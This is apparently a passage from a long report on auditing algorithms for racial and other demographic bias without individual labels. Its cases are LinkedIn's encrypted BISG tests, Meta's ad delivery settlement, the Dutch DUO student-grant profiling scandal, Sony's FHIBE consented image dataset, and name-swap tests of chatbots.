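Anyone may know g and n, but decryption requires the two secret prime numbers that multiply to make n. The number r is chosen at random for each encryption, so two encryptions of the same number look different. Multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives an encryption of their sum, because g^a × g^b = g^(a + b). Raising an encrypted number to the power of 8 gives an encryption of 8 times the original.

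### A weighted sum for three people

Suppose the product team has recorded whether a system made an error about each of three members, with 1 for an error and 0 for none. The testing team has each member's probability of belonging to group B. Paillier encryption handles only whole numbers, so the testing team multiplies the probabilities by 10 to get weights.

| Member | Error | Probability of group B | Weight | Weight × error |
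|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 12 | 9 |

The testing team sees the weights but only encrypted versions of the errors. It raises the first encrypted error to the power of 8, the second to the power of 3 and the third to the power of 1, and multiplies the results together. This gives an encrypted 9, which the team can't read. It also produces an encrypted 12 for the total weight.

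Paillier's system can't divide encrypted numbers, so the product team has to decrypt them before dividing. Before sending the totals, the testing team multiplies both by the same random number, say 5. The product team decrypts 45 and 60 and divides them to get 75%, the estimated error rate for group B. The team doesn't learn that the original totals were 9 and 12. For everyone else the weights are 2, 7 and 9, so the estimated error rate is 11 ÷ 18, or 61%.

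Encrypted numbers can't be sorted or compared, so the product team does any ranking before it encrypts its results. To get a confidence interval, the testing team repeats the calculation about 1,000 times, each time on a new random sample of the matched rows. The spread of the answers indicates how much the result could vary by chance.

If a real test included only three people, the product team could learn a lot about each of them from the averages. LinkedIn therefore sets a minimum number of people for each test, requires legal approval and forbids some measurements. These rules also make it harder to identify someone by subtracting one result from another.

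The encryption protects members from a curious employee on either team and from a leak of the stored files. It offers much less protection from LinkedIn itself, because both teams work for the company and it could recalculate the BISG probabilities at any time.

### What the tests found

Osoba and colleagues first checked the encrypted calculations on artificial data with known answers. They created 40,000 ranked lists and set the average difference in relevance between each position and the next. The system's answers were within 0.0003 of the true values for all nine pairs of neighbouring positions. For example, it measured a difference of 0.3400 as 0.3397. This is good evidence that the encrypted arithmetic works, but not that BISG gives the right gap, because the researchers made the artificial members' race probabilities unrelated to their outcomes.

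The first real test covered a system that ranks members. The test compared how relevant each candidate and the next one down later proved to be. If the lower candidate tends to be more relevant when that person is Black and the higher one is white, the system may be ranking Black candidates too low. The test found no significant sign of this in the top six positions, and LinkedIn rated the system's bias as low.

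For this test LinkedIn merged its six categories into two, one for Black, Hispanic and Native American members and one for everyone else. The test needs plenty of examples of each ordered pair of different groups that can appear in neighbouring positions, and merging reduced the number of pairs from 30 to two. This makes a general disadvantage easier to detect, but a problem that affected only Native American members could easily go undetected because they were merged with much larger groups.

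The result also depends on how LinkedIn judges relevance. If it counted a candidate as relevant when a recruiter replied, and recruiters replied less often to Black candidates, the test would treat the recruiters' bias as part of the correct answer.

The second test covered a system that recommends items to members. LinkedIn scored each list of recommendations from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the ideal order, with more weight on the items near the top. It then compared the six groups' average scores. All the 96% confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn rated this system's bias as low too.

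Every group scored below 80% of the system's overall figure, although normally at least one group has to be at or above the average. The overall figure covered everyone in the system's test data, while the group scores covered only the members whom LinkedIn could include. LinkedIn left out members outside the US because BISG works only for the US population, and it left out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. Osoba and colleagues think these exclusions are the most likely cause of the discrepancy.

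If they are right, the system worked considerably better for the people left out of the test. Errors in the race estimates can't explain the shortfall, because the weighted group scores always average to the score for everyone in the test. LinkedIn could investigate without data on race by comparing included and excluded members.

The shortfall also affects how to read the "low bias" rating. LinkedIn designed this measure to flag any group whose score falls too far below the overall figure. Here it based the rating mainly on whether the groups' intervals overlapped and used the overall figure only as context. That is reasonable for comparing racial groups with each other, but it does not explain a possible gap of more than 20% between regions.

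### How much a finding of low bias is worth

Weighting can exaggerate a gap or, as in the two-area lending example, hide most of it, so finding no gap is weak evidence of equality. If only the first of the three members above belongs to group B, the true gap in error rates is 50 percentage points, but the weighted estimate is 14. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members with uncertain probabilities contribute almost equally to every group's average and pull the measured gaps towards zero. Such members are common, since about 90% of members have no BISG probability as high as 82.5%.

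LinkedIn's confidence intervals don't account for this bias, and requiring that they not overlap makes a gap even harder to detect. Suppose two groups' scores are independent and each has a standard error of one point. A standard test would count a gap of 2.8 points as significant, but the two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.9 points. A strict rule is partly justified because six groups give 15 comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by chance. However, LinkedIn can then rate a system's bias as low when a standard test would have found a difference.

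The results don't cover the states LinkedIn excluded, where privacy laws protect residents from having their race estimated. That protection also means LinkedIn can't tell from these results whether its systems treat racial groups equally in those states.

LinkedIn is also evaluating itself. Its staff designed the tests, set the standard for low bias, ran the calculations and wrote the paper, which describes the two systems only in general terms. An outside organisation could in principle take over the testing team's role, since the encryption would stop it from seeing individual results. But it would need members' names and locations to calculate the BISG probabilities, so LinkedIn would have to share more personal data to make the evaluation more independent.

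The system was expensive to build. Osoba and colleagues found that testing the code for two teams cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable code for one. Each team's program could work alone but fail when the other team's program sent data at the wrong time or in the wrong format. Engineers also had little to inspect when something went wrong, because the values were encrypted.

An organisation could get much the same estimates without encryption by letting one trusted team see both tables, as many US lenders do. The encryption makes misuse and leaks less likely but doesn't make the estimates more accurate. A company with a limited budget may do better to spend it on collecting self-reported labels from a representative sample.

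### Airbnb's perceived race data

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse compares guests by perceived race, the race other people might associate with a user based on their first name and profile photo. An outside organisation assigns the labels. To keep these labels from being tied to accounts, Airbnb uses k-anonymity, which requires at least k records to share each combination of identifying details. If k is 5, someone who knows how many bookings a guest made can narrow the search to no fewer than five records. If all five people had the same perceived race, that person would still learn the guest's label, so Airbnb also requires each set of matching records to contain several different races. To achieve this, it has to blur some of the booking figures, which makes the measurements less precise.

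In a sample of 750,000 booking requests from 2021, Airbnb hosts accepted 91.4% of those from guests perceived as Black and 94.1% of those from guests perceived as white, according to The Spokesman-Review, a US newspaper. Requests from guests perceived as Black therefore failed almost one and a half times as often (8.6% against 5.9%). Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) confirms that this was the widest gap between any two groups. Airbnb announced the same year that success rates had since risen for every group and that the gaps had narrowed, partly because of changes based on the project's findings. Like LinkedIn, Airbnb is reporting figures it produced about its own performance.

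### Meta's court-supervised advertising system

In 2022 the US government accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of discriminating in how it chose which users saw housing advertisements. Meta denied this but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which changes who sees an advertisement while it is running. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race with a version of BISG that has extra privacy protection. It compares each group's share of an advertisement's showings with that group's share of all advertising shown to eligible users, then adjusts its bids to bring the two closer. The agreed targets included a racial difference of no more than 10% for 81% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times.

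Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by running identical advertisements with and without it. The racial difference was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. But across all 36 comparisons, which also covered gender, advertisements run with the system reached about 10% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. The system could meet its targets without reaching more people partly because the targets count showings, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. When the researchers split the budget equally between groups, they generally reached more people in every group.

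A reviewer paid by Meta checked whether the company met the targets, using totals that Meta supplied. Meta added random noise to the totals for privacy but didn't disclose how much, and Imana and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to distinguish noise from misreporting. Ebadolahi (2025) concludes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that nobody outside the company can fully audit the system. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court supervision would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties have extended the settlement, it no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or submit to the reviewer's checks.

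## Dutch student grants and labels held by a statistics office

LinkedIn and Meta estimate race because they have no record of it for most of their users, but the Dutch national statistics office, CBS, has records of where residents and their parents were born. In 2024 it used them to count how often a government agency had checked students of different origins for grant fraud. The agency received only group totals, so it did not learn any individual student's origin.

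The Dutch agency DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. Some students claimed the higher grant while still living at home. *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from the Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), describes the four steps DUO used to look for them from 2012 to June 2023. First, a formula gave each student a risk score. DUO staff then went through the list of scored students and chose whom to check. Next, an outside firm visited the address or made enquiries in the neighbourhood. Finally, DUO decided whether the student lived there, and if not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

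### A score from education, age and distance

The formula appears in a paper on the case by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. The adjustment of up to 30 points depended on the student's age in different records.

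Two 21-year-olds who each live three kilometres from their parents would both get 65 points before education level is taken into account. The final score would be 78 for a student at the lowest vocational level and 52 for one at university. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk, so only the vocational student would qualify. DUO gave students whose parents' address was unknown a score of zero and put them in a separate "unknown" category.

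The Ministerie van OCW has stressed that this was a set of fixed rules, not AI. An evaluator would measure a machine-learning model's results in the same way, but would find it harder to trace the results to particular inputs.

Officials had warnings long before anyone measured the effect. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation the consulting firm did for the ministry, found that documents from February 2010, when officials were still designing the checks, noted that the selection mostly picked vocational students whose surnames did not sound Dutch. In 2013, DUO's records mentioned a certain bias in the outside inspectors' reports. In 2022, DUO told the minister that it saw no sign of criteria based on nationality, but that it would find it hard to judge itself and a third party should investigate. Nobody did until journalists reported in June 2023 that students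 with a migration background were heavily over-represented among those contesting DUO's decisions.

DUO replied that its algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality. This was true, but it also meant that DUO had no data to test the accusation. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that the early evidence relied on surnames and people's assessments.

### A first estimate from neighbourhoods

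PwC could not get data on each student's origin in the time it had, so it combined students' postcodes with CBS figures for the share of residents with a migration background in each neighbourhood. About a quarter of the students lived in neighbourhoods where that share was at least 40%, and PwC compared them with the rest. It applied the 80% rule from US hiring in reverse, because being selected was a disadvantage here.

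The disparity was clearest at the second step, when staff chose whom to visit. Moving the 40% cut-off to anywhere between 30% and 50% did not change the results. PwC found no disproportionate effect on the final decisions to withdraw a grant. It called the bias "plausible" and said the data did not allow more certainty.

Neighbourhoods are an imprecise substitute for labels. A student of Dutch origin who rents a room in a mixed area is counted in the minority, and a student with Moroccan parents in a mostly Dutch area is counted in the majority. These errors can hide much of a gap, as in the two-area lending example. The government still considered the evidence strong enough to act on, and apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, two months before CBS delivered its totals.

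### What DUO sent and what came back

DUO had also hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit foundation. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses the CBS totals, which CBS produced as follows:

1. DUO sent CBS records of the students, with details such as their education, age, distance from their parents, risk category, selection for a check and the outcome of any visit.
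2. CBS linked these to its own data on where the students and their parents were born, and analysed them in a secure environment.
3. It sorted the students into five groups. Two covered students born outside Europe and students born elsewhere in Europe. Two more covered students born in the Netherlands to a parent from outside Europe or from elsewhere in Europe. The last covered students of Dutch origin.
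4. It counted the students of each origin in every category that DUO had asked about, rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten.
5. It gave the totals to DUO and Algorithm Audit on 6 May 2024 and published them two weeks later.

The request covered 1,401 groups. Most of the analysis is about students who held the grant on 1 February 2014 or 1 February 2019. In 2014 the grant was still open to new students at every level of education. By 2019 most recipients were vocational students, because the government had ended the grant for new students at the other levels.

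Rounding hardly affects national totals, but it matters for small groups. Taken by itself, a reported 30 out of 40 students could mean anything from 25 out of 44 (57%) to 34 out of 35 (97%).

### Over-representation at each stage

The table shows the results for 2014. "Non-European origin" means that the student, or a parent, was born outside Europe.

| Stage | Students | Non-European origin | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
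|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22% | |
| Rated high risk by the formula | 42,800 | 36% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a visit | 2,810 | 63% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86% | Not reported |

Two of the formula's three inputs, education level and distance from parents, caused its share of the disparity. At the lowest vocational levels, 63% of students were of non-European origin, compared with 13% at university. Students of non-European origin also tended to live closer to their parents. The third input, age, partly offset these effects, because these students were older on average and the formula gave older students fewer points.

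The staff's choices then made the disparity much larger. Among students the formula had rated high risk, those of non-European origin were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, though its study did not examine the cause. The working instructions may partly explain the disparity. They told staff not to send inspectors to student houses, and PwC cites research showing that students without a migration background are over-represented in these houses. Staff also considered the distance to the parents' home, which the formula had already counted.

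The larger disparity came from the people using the score, so evaluating the formula alone would have missed most of the problem.

The 2019 results also depend on what the evaluator compares. Among students who received a score, 48% of those of non-European origin were rated high risk, against 34% of everyone else (calculated from Algorithm Audit's totals). Among all students, those of non-European origin were rated high risk 0.9 times as often as those of Dutch origin. That ratio suggests a fair formula, but it includes many refugees and other immigrants whom the formula had put in the "unknown" category because their parents' address was unknown. Staff still selected students of non-European origin 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

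### Did the visits find more misuse?

A defender of the checks could point to the last row of the table. Based on the 2014 totals, inspectors found misuse by about 60% of the students of non-European origin they visited, but by only 17% of the other students they visited. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of violations among students of non-European origin mostly to excessive checking. Checking a group more often increases the number of violations found, but it does not by itself increase the share of visits that find one.

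The totals don't show what explains the difference. Students of non-European origin on the staff's list may have misused the grant more often, or inspectors may have judged similar evidence more harshly. Algorithm Audit could not investigate bias in the visits. DUO's checks of random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 would have been the best way to compare real rates of misuse, but they covered only about 600 people, too few for the comparison. PwC's neighbourhood method had not shown this difference, which is a good reason to prefer the CBS labels.

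A higher rate of misuse would not have justified the formula by itself. EU law allows a practice that disadvantages one group if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The random samples showed that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO could have checked this years earlier without data on anyone's origin.

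### Searching for disadvantaged groups without labels

Algorithm Audit also tried a method for organisations that can't get such totals. It uses clustering, in which software groups similar records, to look for groups with unusually bad results.

The evaluator first picks an outcome, here whether the formula rated a student high risk. The software starts with all students in one cluster. At each step it takes the cluster whose members' outcomes vary most and splits it in two by education, age and distance. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has an average outcome no better than the original's. It stops when no cluster can be split further.

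A program that searches for differences will find some by chance. Holstege and colleagues therefore built the clusters from 80% of the records and tested the differences on the other 20%, with a stricter threshold for significance when there were several clusters. In their simulations, these precautions prevented false findings of bias.

The researchers left out the 34,050 students in the "unknown" category, and the software divided the rest of the 2014 students into three clusters. They then used CBS's totals for each combination of education, age and distance to estimate how many students in each cluster were of non-European origin.

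| Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European origin | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |

The order matches the official totals, as does the order of the two clusters found in the 2019 data. In one cluster, 46% of students were rated high risk and 36% were of non-European origin, compared with 17% and 14% in the other. All the differences were statistically significant.

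This is weaker support for the method than it looks. The software received the same three characteristics that the formula used, so its output mostly showed that the formula gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents, which anyone could see by reading the formula. The software could not show that these students were disproportionately of non-European origin. The researchers learned that from CBS. Most members of the worst cluster were of Dutch or other European origin.

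The clusters also understate the gap. Among students with a score in 2014, about 37% of those of non-European origin were rated high risk, compared with 16% of everyone else, a gap of 21 percentage points. Assigning each student their cluster's average chance of a high-risk rating gives a gap of about 10 points.

The results also depend on the search settings. In Algorithm Audit's first search, which used a different minimum cluster size, the worst cluster contained only students from the higher vocational levels, so it left out the lowest levels, where the share of students of non-European origin was greatest. An evaluator without the official totals would not have known that anything was missing.

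The method is still useful as an early warning because it is free, needs no sensitive data and can run before a system goes into use. Holstege and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for human experts and say it can't establish discrimination by itself. The method might have been more informative here if the outcome had been selection for a visit, since staff made those choices partly on grounds outside the formula.

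### Repayments and a new system

DUO stopped using the risk profile in June 2023 and has since checked students at random, apart from some vulnerable groups. In October 2024 a court annulled one of its decisions because the evidence came from a discriminatory selection. The government expected other courts to agree, and the next month it announced that it would reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the old process. This affects about 10,000 students. The government set aside €61 million, including €14 million for administration, and accepted that some of the money would go to people who had misused the grant.

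Repayments began in September 2025, according to a letter from the Ministerie van OCW (2026). The ministry also plans to offer damages of €2,000 plus interest to the students it penalised, and €500 to about 12,000 others who were visited by inspectors but not penalised. The scheme will cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and should finish in 2030. Regularly testing who was being selected would almost certainly have cost far less.

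The Dutch data protection authority also found that the algorithm discriminated indirectly and that DUO's use of personal data was therefore unlawful, according to the technology news site Computable. DUO broke the law even though it had followed one principle of data protection by not holding data on students' origin.

The ministry still wants to target checks at students who are more likely to misuse the grant. It has promised to test the proposed criteria for links with migration background before using them, and to have independent experts review the new algorithm. In April 2026 the new process was still in development.

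### A British test with fewer characteristics

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has faced a similar problem with a machine-learning model that flags possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Documents the department released in late 2024 under freedom-of-information law showed significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for disparities by race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. The public spending watchdog had reported in 2023 that such testing was limited partly because claimants often skipped the optional questions about their background.

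The Dutch method avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on who chooses to answer. But nobody asked the students whether CBS could use their family history in this way.

### What the Dutch method depends on

Few evaluators could copy the CBS study exactly. It needed a national body that already held the labels, could legally link them to another agency's records and was willing to do so. US agencies mostly lack race data that they can link to their own results. A private company may also find it harder than a government agency to arrange such a study. Where such a study is possible, evaluators may be unable to use the EU's exception for bias testing, which applies only if other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough.

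The labels also reflect the statistics office's categories rather than the students' own. CBS stopped using the term "migration background" in 2022 and replaced its division between Western and non-Western countries with one based on continents. "Non-European" puts the child of a Moroccan immigrant in the same group as the child of an American one. Students whose grandparents were immigrants count as Dutch, although an official can't tell from a foreign-sounding surname whether a student's parents or grandparents immigrated. If DUO also checked these students more often, the study understates the disparity.

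Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as origin. The CBS totals did not cover socio-economic status.

Follow-up questions are hard to answer when auditors receive only totals. For 2019, Algorithm Audit wanted to focus on vocational students, but DUO had not requested risk categories by type of education, so the auditors had to include everyone in that part of the analysis. A researcher with individual records could have made this change in minutes, but the auditors would have needed another request to CBS.

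Finally, the study came late. CBS delivered its totals almost a year after the press reports and 12 years after the checks began, and the main results describe students from 2014. PwC reports that government auditors found DUO had not deleted or anonymised any personal data from this process since 2011, which broke the GDPR. That failure may have helped make the study possible, because an evaluation that looks so far back needs old records. If DUO had requested the same totals every year, it could have deleted the individual records on time and seen the disparity while the checks were still running.

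## Testing on paid volunteers and on changed names

Most companies can't ask a statistics office to match their users with official records, but they can look for some performance gaps without labelling any users. They can test the system on photographs or recordings of paid volunteers who have reported their own demographics. They can also send the system the same request under different names and compare the answers.

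### Face tests built from public images

Early evaluators of face software mostly used pictures that were already public, such as the photographs of parliamentarians in Gender Shades. The IMDB-WIKI dataset contains pictures of actors from a film website and Wikipedia. Such pictures cost little to collect, but the people in them have not agreed to be used in the test.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 datasets that researchers had used to test image software for fairness. Most of the images came from the web. The creators of seven well-known datasets had withdrawn them, usually without saying why, although critics had objected to collecting people's pictures from the web. Newer datasets can still contain data from withdrawn ones.

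Meta instead paid people to appear in short videos for its Casual Conversations dataset. Participants gave their own age and gender, while trained staff judged their skin tone. Most of the videos show only the head and shoulders of someone facing the camera indoors, so they are little use for testing software that must recognise a whole body or a face turned away.

Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI, the electronics company's research arm, built a dataset called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE. It includes fewer people than either version of Casual Conversations, but they come from many more places.

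| Dataset | People | Size | Where | Labels from participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations, version 1 | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Five US cities | Age, gender |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Seven countries | Age, gender, language, disability, location |
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 images | 81 countries and areas | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and many others |

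### How Sony recruited its volunteers

Sony collected the photographs through three data vendors, which recruited people online. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test to make sure they could understand the instructions and consent form. Each could send up to ten photographs, including old ones.

Sony wrote the consent form to meet the GDPR's requirements. The form described how Sony would use and share participants' sensitive data, and participants had to agree to the publication of pictures that could identify them. Sony told the vendors not to reward participants for recruiting others or help them sign up, because this could make people feel pressured or rushed.

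The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that. People in web datasets receive nothing. Participants can withdraw later and keep the money. If they do, Sony removes their pictures and tries to replace them with pictures of someone similar. Removing the withdrawn pictures from every copy that other organisations have downloaded would be much harder.

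Even so, this is better consent than most companies can get from their own users or employees, because nobody's job, loan or account depends on saying yes.

Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender, since people are more likely to share their pronouns publicly, and for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. It also collected information on disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but published only totals for these. An outside evaluator therefore can't use FHIBE's labels to check whether a system works worse for disabled people. Publishing only totals protects participants whose faces are already public, but it leaves out disabled people, as many other evaluations do.

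To protect bystanders, Sony used an image generator to paint over them and details such as number plates. This changed about 10% of the images. Xiang and colleagues ran four kinds of image software on the pictures before and after the changes and found no significant difference in performance.

### Cost and fraud

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Only 10,318 images made it into the dataset, so the total came to about $74 per published image, or $380 per person. These figures exclude the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked at least part-time on the project over two to three years.

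Many of the rejected images were of poor quality or broke the project's rules. Sony rejected another 5,855 images, a fifth of all it had bought, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms.

It also removed 3,848 images because the sender might not have been the person pictured. Some of these images, for example, were already on the web. The researchers then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online. If the rate was the same among the rest, there were nearly 60 more. Some of these people may have submitted photographs they had posted themselves. But if someone sent in a stranger's picture, the person shown never consented, and someone else made up the "self-reported" labels.

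Fair pay may have encouraged this cheating. The vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave cheats a reason to send pictures of them. The images that Sony removed were more likely than the rest to show older people, so the checks reduced the share of a group that was already scarce.

### What FHIBE showed about existing models

Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The groups with the best results more often included people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. The groups with the worst results more often included people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

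There were many exceptions. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on a group who used "he" and had African ancestry. Another, MTCNN, did worst on a group who used "he" and had European ancestry, and best on a group who used "she" and had African ancestry. A company therefore can't assume that its model has the same gaps as someone else's.

FHIBE also records details such as hairstyle, pose and lighting, which helped the researchers look for causes of differences in accuracy. Face detectors worked better for people who used "she" than for people who used "he". For RetinaFace, an important reason was that more of the people who used "he" were bald. Three models that compare faces were less accurate for people who used "she", and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A developer could respond by making these models less sensitive to changes in hairstyle,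 which might not require more photographs of women.

The labels also helped to explain why two datasets gave opposite results. Person detectors were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE, but for lighter-skinned people on FACET, where annotators had judged skin tone by eye. For one model, much of the discrepancy was due to how much of the body was visible. When the researchers looked only at FHIBE images that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. An evaluator who had used either dataset alone, without these details, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about skin tone.

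Gaps were much larger when the researchers divided people by both skin tone and ancestry than when they used only one. This matters because evaluators often use skin tone in place of race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that Gender Shades did so because racial categories change over time and between places. But some of the increase probably comes from small groups, since dividing people more finely makes extreme results more likely. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone splits FHIBE into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Xiang and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only groups of at least ten people and using a stricter test of significance.

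They also tested two models that connect images with text. When asked what crime the person in a picture had committed, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often about people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry. BLIP-2 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

### When a test photograph is easier than real life

People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, which is probably one reason models often did better on it than on images from the web. FHIBE scored 70 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 29 and 42 for the two versions of Casual Conversations and between 86 and 151 for three datasets collected without the consent of the people shown.

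A test set with too many easy pictures can understate the performance gap between groups. Suppose a phone fails to recognise its owner 2% of the time in good light, for both group A and group B. In dim light it fails 10% of the time for group A and 20% for group B. If 10% of the test pictures are dim, the overall failure rates are 2.8% and 3.8%, a gap of one percentage point. If people unlock their phones in dim light half the time, the failure rates in real use are 6% and 11%, a gap of five points.

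Because FHIBE records lighting, an evaluator could give the dim pictures more weight to match how often customers use their phones in dim light. The evaluator wouldn't need to know any customer's race, provided that both groups use their phones in similar light. If members of group B work at night more often, the company also needs to know that, and it can't learn it from FHIBE.

The choice of volunteers also affects the result. About 85% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, Asia and Oceania, which makes up for the shortage of such images in many older datasets. Only 4.4%, or about 450 images, come from Europe. A European company that wanted to compare several ethnic groups within Europe would have too few images of each group.

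### Changing a cue and keeping the request

A test set of volunteers shows how a system performs for different people. Evaluators can also ask whether a system would treat the same person differently if that person belonged to another group. Wang and colleagues give the formal version, called counterfactual fairness:

P(Ŷ(S ← s) | X, S) = P(Ŷ(S ← s′) | X, S)

Ŷ is the system's decision, S is the person's group, and X is everything else known about them. The arrow means the evaluator imagines changing the group to s or s′. The decision is fair in this sense if its probability stays the same.

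Nobody can change a real person's race and observe the result. Race may have affected the person's schooling, address and income, so working out how a system would have treated them if they were of another race requires a model of cause and effect. Evaluators usually run a simpler test in which they change one cue, such as a name, and leave the rest of the input alone. A participant in Boufaied and colleagues' interviews did something similar by comparing a chatbot's answers about Christians and Muslims.

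The evaluator chooses each name to suggest a particular group, so nobody has to guess the race of a real customer. The test relies on the same statistical link between names and groups that US lenders use to infer race, and the link is imperfect here too. A name that is common among Black Americans may also suggest a person's age or income, so a different answer from the system isn't always a response to race alone.

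### OpenAI's name study

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT answered the same request differently depending on the user's name. Its researchers used the term "first-person fairness" for how fairly a chatbot treats the person using it. The study covered six language models, 66 tasks, two genders and four racial and ethnic groups, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*.

In one example, a user asked for five simple projects for "ECE". The chatbot suggested early childhood education projects when the user was named Jessica, and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user was named William. Either interpretation could be right, but choosing between them by name reflects a stereotype about men's and women's work.

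To find such cases, OpenAI had to compare a very large number of answers, some of them to requests from real conversations. It gave most of this work to another language model, GPT-4o, which reported general patterns. OpenAI's staff therefore had to read far fewer private chats, but the company still used those conversations for a purpose that users may not have expected.

To check GPT-4o's judgement, OpenAI had people rate some of the same material from public chats. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial and ethnic ones. A low measured rate is therefore less convincing for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes.

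OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of request to older models. The overall quality of the answers did not differ by name. These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. The study was mostly in English, used common US names and did not cover non-binary people. OpenAI acknowledged that many users never give their name and that other information about them probably affects the answers.

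*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that automates the search for biased chatbot answers. It writes questions, scores the answers and then changes the questions towards topics where bias is more likely, such as parental care when testing for differences by sex. Some versions state the user's group, while others imply it, for instance with a first name. Since the program writes its own questions, nobody has to read real users' chats. However, because it seeks out biased answers, it can't show how often an ordinary user would get one.

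### What a name swap finds and what it misses

Suppose a housing charity runs a chatbot, and an evaluator wants to know whether it serves Black and white tenants equally well. The evaluator takes typical questions about repairs, written in standard English, and sends each one twice, once signed "Emily" and once signed "Lakisha". The chatbot gives a useful answer to 90% of Emily's questions and 88% of Lakisha's. Only the name differs, so if the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the name must have caused the two-point gap.

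To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 3,800 questions under each name. Sending a chatbot 7,600 messages is inexpensive compared with recruiting that many volunteers.

Now suppose that the charity's white tenants really do ask only this kind of question, while its Black tenants send a wider mix:

| Requests from Black tenants | Share of requests | Useful answers |
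|---|---|---|
| Repairs, in standard English | 50% | 88% |
| Repairs, in African American English | 30% | 75% |
| Housing benefits, in standard English | 20% | 60% |

Black tenants get a useful answer 78.5% of the time, compared with 90% for white tenants, a true gap of 11.5 points. The name swap detected 2 of those points. Of the rest, 3.9 come from the chatbot's difficulty with the dialect and 5.6 from its poor answers about benefits.

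Sending the Black tenants' own questions under both names wouldn't solve this. The chatbot would misunderstand the dialect almost as often when the message was signed "Emily", so the evaluator would again find a gap of about two points. A name swap changes only the name, so it doesn't measure the effect of the other differences, which cause most of the harm here.

The evaluator could change the dialect instead of the name. Wang and colleagues note that dialect may be the most important feature to examine in software that detects toxic language. But if a language model writes the second version in African American English, the result may be a caricature. Paying people who speak the dialect to write their own questions would give better evidence but cost more.

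The problem with benefits questions is easier to find, because the charity can compare topics without knowing anyone's race. It would then know that the chatbot needs better information about benefits, but not how much the problem contributed to a racial gap, because that depends on who asks about benefits.

### Agents, memory and the newer tests

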